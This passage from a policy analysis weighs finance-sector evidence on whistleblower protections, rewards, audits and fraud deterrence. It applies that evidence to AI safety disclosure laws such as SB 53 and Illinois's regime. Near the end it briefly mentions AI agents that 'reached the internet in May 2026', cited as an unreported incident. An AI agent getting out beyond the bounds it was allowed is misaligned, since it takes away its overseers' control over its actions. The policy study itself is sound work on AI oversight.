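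Jun's *Regulatory Changes and Quality of Corporate Disclosure* cites a much higher figure from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which found that tips uncovered 42% of 2,110 cases of occupational fraud in 133 countries. Occupational fraud usually means people stealing from their own employer, which the employer wants reported. The 17% figure is closer to the case of an AI developer that files a false report, because it concerns companies that were misleading outsiders, where the employee's own managers may be responsible.

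Employees had an advantage because they came across the evidence in their normal work. Only employees and auditors got most of their information from inside the company. Inside access made a group 15 percentage points more likely to be the one that exposed a fraud, but the effect disappeared when the economists weighted the cases by size. They concluded that the effort of digging for information keeps small frauds hidden, but not large ones.

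Outsiders might not find a serious falsehood even at a company as prominent as OpenAI or Google. In finance, short sellers and analysts, who together exposed 28% of the frauds, had a reason to look because they make their living by working out what a company's shares are worth. No comparable profession checks AI safety claims, and a watchdog group such as the Midas Project earns nothing if its allegations turn out to be right.

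Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe frauds that nobody caught, frauds that a company stopped before the public heard of them, or frauds that managers decided not to commit because an employee might talk.

### Protection, rewards and stricter audits

Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. Like SB 53, it forbade retaliation, required an anonymous internal channel, in this case for accounting concerns, and paid whistleblowers nothing. The Act also tightened disclosure by banning audit firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited, having a committee of independent directors choose the auditor, and adding checks on companies' internal controls.

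After the Act, auditors' share of exposed frauds rose from 6% to 24%, while employees' share fell from 18% to 13%. There are too few cases to conclude that stricter auditing replaced insiders. Employees exposed five of the 38 frauds in the later period, and two more would have made their share the same as before the Act. The shares also add up to 100%, so when one group's share rises, the others' combined share must fall. Leaving out the auditors' cases, employees exposed 20% of the frauds before the Act and 17% after it. Weighted by size, their share rose from 15% to 24%.

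Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Act's protections had encouraged employees to come forward. They suggest that a law can protect an employee's current job but not their later career, and that the job is worth little if the company goes bankrupt after the exposure. They could not isolate the effect of any one reform because so many took effect at almost the same time.

In 82% of the cases where the employee's name became public, the employee reported losing the job, resigning under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. In more than a third of all cases, the employee stayed anonymous. One named employee, George Galatis, was an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities. His dispute began over operational safety standards, which makes his case one of the closest in the sample to that of an AI safety researcher. His co-workers shunned him, and he said that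 given the choice again, he would not do it. The sample includes only employees who chose to speak out, so those who kept quiet may have had even more to lose.

Money seems to have encouraged employees to report fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who reveals fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such claims are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 health-care frauds (41%), compared with 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14%).

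Because this comparison is between industries, something about health care other than rewards could explain the gap. Dyck and colleagues tested three possibilities. If rewards had attracted baseless claims, a larger share of health-care suits should have failed, but 37% were dismissed or settled for small sums, compared with 58% in other industries. Employees in other regulated industries were no more likely than average to speak up. Differences in the number of management layers did not explain the gap either. Billing fraud may simply be easier for ordinary staff to recognise, and 17 cases is a small sample.

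Rewards would work less well under SB 53, because the state can recover so little. Whistleblowers in three of the health-care cases received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, though only after years. A 30% share of SB 53's maximum fine for one violation would be $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million of equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk at OpenAI. If California copied the SEC's later reward programme, which pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, an employee who exposed a single violation of SB 53 would get nothing.

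The same study suggests a problem with relying on auditors, as Illinois will from 2028. Half of the audit firms that exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% when some other outsider exposed the fraud and about 5% in an ordinary year. Only 16 audit firms had exposed a fraud, but the difference is large, and the economists found no reliable sign that doing so brought in new clients. Illinois's rule against tying an auditor's payment to the findings would not stop a developer from hiring a different auditor the following year.

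### Whether the threat of insiders makes accounts more honest

Counting exposed frauds cannot show whether a whistleblower law deters fraud. Lee explains that this count is the number of frauds companies commit multiplied by the chance of detection, and a law may lower the first while raising the second. Suppose companies commit 100 frauds and 20% come to light. If a new law reduces the frauds to 80 and raises the detection rate to 25%, researchers would count 20 exposed frauds in both periods and might conclude that the law had done nothing.

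Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, tried to measure how much fraud a whistleblower reward programme prevented. The SEC started the programme in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and it pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in successful cases. It covered every listed American company at nearly the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

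By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own false claims acts that could cover financial fraud. If the pension fund of one of those states owned shares in a company, a person who exposed the company's false accounts could already claim a reward from the state. The federal programme should therefore have changed less for those companies than for the rest. Berger and Lee compared how the two groups' accounts changed after the federal programme began.

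Berger and Lee used the F-score, which estimates from a company's published accounts how likely it is that managers have manipulated them. Among companies newly subject to a reward law, this probability fell by 12% to 22% relative to companies already subject to one. They report that state false claims acts had a similar effect, reducing the probability by 11.5%, and that the effect was stronger where the rewards were larger.

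This is the best causal evidence available on whistleblower laws and compulsory disclosure. The state acts changed the chance that somebody would profit from exposing a company, but they imposed no new reporting requirements, and companies had the same duty to publish accounts throughout.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the federal programme. State pension funds, however, may choose unusual companies. Lee checked this in the dissertation, an earlier version of the work on state laws, by looking at states whose acts covered only fraud against Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Ownership by those states' funds had no effect on the F-score, which suggests that the law mattered rather than the funds' choice of companies.

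The F-score is a weaker part of this evidence. Researchers built it from frauds that had come to light, and the model behind it identifies about 70% of companies that misstated their accounts. A company that learned to falsify its accounts in a less recognisable way would also appear to have become more honest. The size of the effect is uncertain too. The dissertation put the fall after the federal programme at 7.3%, well below the published range. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) presents a separate study by Wiedman and Zhu, which found an effect in the same direction.

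The two versions also report different results for audit fees. In the dissertation, fees fell by 4% to 5% after companies became subject to reward laws. Lee read this as a sign that companies had tightened their internal controls and needed less outside checking, which would make the threat of whistleblowers a partial substitute for audits. The published paper found no effect on audit fees, which leaves little support for that argument.

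Berger and Lee use an estimate that 11.2% of large listed companies are committing fraud at any time. A 17% reduction, the middle of their range, would prevent fraud at 1.9% of large companies, or about 45 of the roughly 2,400 that Dyck and colleagues counted around the year 2000. Employees exposed 26 frauds in the same population over nine years, or about three a year. The comparison is rough because the periods and measures differ, but it suggests that the threat of whistleblowers prevents far more false accounts than whistleblowers expose, as in the deterrence model.

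The threat worked without many successful whistleblowers. Lee's analysis of the federal programme ends in 2014, and the SEC had rewarded only 34 people by 2016. Managers were presumably reacting to the programme's existence and the size of the possible rewards. An AI company might likewise respond to a reporting channel that its employees rarely use.

Jun studied the accounts and voluntary disclosures of American companies, using 10,192 yearly observations from 2007 to 2014. Jun checked whether the digits in the accounts followed Benford's law, a pattern in which low first digits are much more common than high ones. Invented numbers often break this pattern. After Dodd-Frank, the accounts fitted it better, and managers published voluntary earnings forecasts earlier and more often.

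The forecasts became slightly less precise, however, which Jun interprets as caution under tougher enforcement. AI companies have a similar incentive to write vaguer safety frameworks. Jun's causal evidence is weaker than Berger and Lee's because the main analysis compares companies before and after the Act, and the earlier years include the 2008 financial crisis, when managers found earnings unusually hard to predict. The results also held in Jun's tests with comparison groups.

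### Companies after an allegation

Other studies follow companies that someone has already accused. Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* uses complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles retaliation claims under Sarbanes-Oxley. According to Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*, Wilde compared 317 large listed companies that had faced such a complaint between 2003 and 2010 with similar companies with no known complaint. The accused companies misreported less and avoided tax less aggressively for at least two years afterwards.

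Wilde's explanation is that managers expect closer attention from regulators after a complaint. Another explanation is that companies attract complaints when their accounting is at its worst and would have improved anyway. Comparing these companies with similar ones reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because complaints don't occur at random.

The design also depends on managers knowing about the complaint. Someone who claims retaliation has to name the employer, which then has to defend itself. If a covered employee at an AI company reports quietly to California's Attorney General, the company gets no such warning unless the state acts. In Wilde's cases, the improvement came only after an employee said that the company had already punished her, so a law that works this way protects investors only after the first person to speak may have been harmed.

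Investors punish accused companies as well. In *Whistle-Blowing* (2010), Robert Bowen, Andrew Call and Shiva Rajgopal found that share prices fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market over the five days around a public allegation. The average fall was 7.3% when the allegation concerned manipulated earnings. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, prices fell by an average of about 20% in the two days around exposure. That sample includes only cases that ended in a substantial settlement or bankruptcy, while many of the allegations in Bowen and colleagues' study may have been mistaken or minor.

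Insiders also seem to help the authorities after an investigation has begun. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, matched 934 employee allegations with federal enforcement actions. When a whistleblower was involved, regulators began proceedings sooner, companies and their staff paid larger penalties, and guilty executives served longer prison sentences. ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) reports from the same study that companies were 8.5% more likely to face financial penalties in these cases, and targeted employees 6.6% more likely to face criminal ones.

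Whistleblowers did not necessarily cause the tougher outcomes. Employees may be more willing to report worse frauds, which would bring harsher penalties anyway. The researchers describe their results as associations, and they looked only at cases where the government took action, which leaves out allegations that officials ignored or rejected.

Officials sometimes ignore good information. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, said he took his evidence about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud to the SEC five times, beginning in May 2000. The scheme collapsed in 2008. Markopolos was an outsider, but officials can also ignore an insider's tip. The SEC also had far more experience with financial accounts than any state office has with frontier models.

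### The finance evidence and the four worlds

All the companies in these studies had to publish accounts, so the researchers compared stronger with weaker whistleblower laws only where disclosure was already mandatory. None of the studies included large listed companies that had whistleblower protection but no duty to disclose. The table sorts the findings by the conclusions they can support.

| Evidence | What the researchers compared | What it supports |
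| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees' share of exposed frauds (Dyck and colleagues) | Different people who exposed frauds | Insiders detect things that audits miss |
| Health care and other industries (Dyck and colleagues) | Duties with common rewards, and duties with rare ones | Rewards increase detection by insiders |
| Before and after Sarbanes-Oxley (Dyck and colleagues) | Weaker and stronger versions of both measures | A faint sign of substitution between auditors and employees |
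| State and federal reward laws (Berger and Lee) | Duties with a new reward law, and duties with an existing one | Insiders make required disclosures more honest, as the deterrence model predicts |
| Companies after a complaint (Wilde) | Accused companies and similar ones | The same, once managers know that someone has complained |
| Enforcement cases (Call and colleagues) | Cases with and without a whistleblower | Insiders may help officials prove a case |
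| Before and after Dodd-Frank (Jun) | The same duties under a weaker and a stronger whistleblower law | Insiders may improve both required and voluntary disclosure |

Berger and Lee's result is the most relevant to the argument. In finance, insiders reported at a higher rate when they had more reason to do so, which contradicts the assumption of a fixed reporting rate that makes the measures substitutes in the independent-detection model.

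For whistleblower reward laws to complement compulsory accounts through deterrence, they must raise the share of companies with honest accounts, but a rise alone doesn't prove complementarity. On Berger and Lee's figures, reward laws add 1.9 percentage points to that share among large companies. The two measures are complements on that outcome only if reward laws would add less if accounts were not compulsory.

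If companies had no duty to publish accounts, insiders might have fewer violations to report. Reward laws pay for reports of violations, and a company without that duty could legally keep quiet about its losses. But companies would still make claims to attract investors, and lying to get investors' money would be fraud with or without the duty. Insiders could then have plenty to report, and there would be no audits to catch the lies first. The evidence therefore leans towards mandated transparency and whistleblowing being complements, but it doesn't settle the matter.

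The finance data suggest that disclosure can substitute for whistleblowing in detecting fraud. Published accounts gave analysts, short sellers and journalists something to check, and those three groups exposed 41% of the frauds that outsiders or employees brought to light. Without the accounts, they would presumably have found fewer, and employees would have exposed a larger share. Required disclosure can therefore leave employees with less to find while making the possibility that they will report a more useful deterrent.

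### Differences between finance and frontier AI

Accounting has well-established standards for deciding whether a statement is false. Companies follow shared rules on when to count a sale as revenue, and a company that broke them can restate its accounts. AI evaluators have no such rules. Bommasani and colleagues point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, so two competent testers could disagree about whether a model is dangerous. The findings from finance therefore apply better to factual disclosures than to judgements about safety.

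Regulators in older industries also have inspectors. Kolt and colleagues note that aviation regulators can carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology and that financial regulators get privileged access to new products. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no similar powers, so officials have fewer ways to confirm what an AI employee reports.

Inspectors sometimes find problems they were not looking for. The industry regulators in Dyck and colleagues' sample, which include the federal agencies for aviation, energy and drugs, exposed twice as many frauds as the SEC did. They sometimes uncovered false accounts while using powers unrelated to accounting. An AI inspector checking how a company secures its model weights might similarly notice that a required test never happened.

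Penalties in finance are much larger than those under SB 53. The median company in Dyck and colleagues' sample paid $34 million in fines and settlements. If an insider has a 20% chance of exposing a fraud, the expected cost is $6.8 million, compared with $200,000 for one violation fined at SB 53's maximum of $1 million. Executives in finance can also go to prison, whereas SB 53 fines only the company. The deterrent effect that Berger and Lee measured reflects all of these penalties and the fall in the share price. A confidential report to the Attorney General would not move a share price unless the state acted on it publicly.

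The strongest finance evidence also concerns rewards, which SB 53 does not offer. Sarbanes-Oxley is the closest match to California's approach, and Dyck and colleagues found no increase in whistleblowing after it. Wilde found that companies did behave better under the same Act, but only where an employee had filed a complaint. Some companies opposed the federal reward programme because they feared that employees would bypass internal channels. Lee reports that researchers found the companies that lobbied against the programme tended to have weaker internal channels than other companies. Investors seemed to welcome the programme at those companies, since their shares rose more around the dates when it moved forward.

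The finance studies offer little evidence about facts that fall outside reporting duties, such as the agents that reached the internet in May 2026, because the whistleblowers in them exposed false statements about company finances, which the law already required companies to report honestly. Even voluntary collections of AI incidents tend to leave out events that caused no harm. Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports of harm but did not track near misses, and they proposed that developers report these too.

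Researchers will also struggle to repeat the finance studies with AI companies, because there are too few of them. Jun had more than 10,000 observations, while SB 53 may cover as few as five to eight companies. Illinois comes closest to a natural experiment, because its whistleblower provisions start a year before its framework and audit duties. But the largest developers already publish frameworks under Californian law, so even in 2027 their Illinois employees will be working at companies with disclosure duties.
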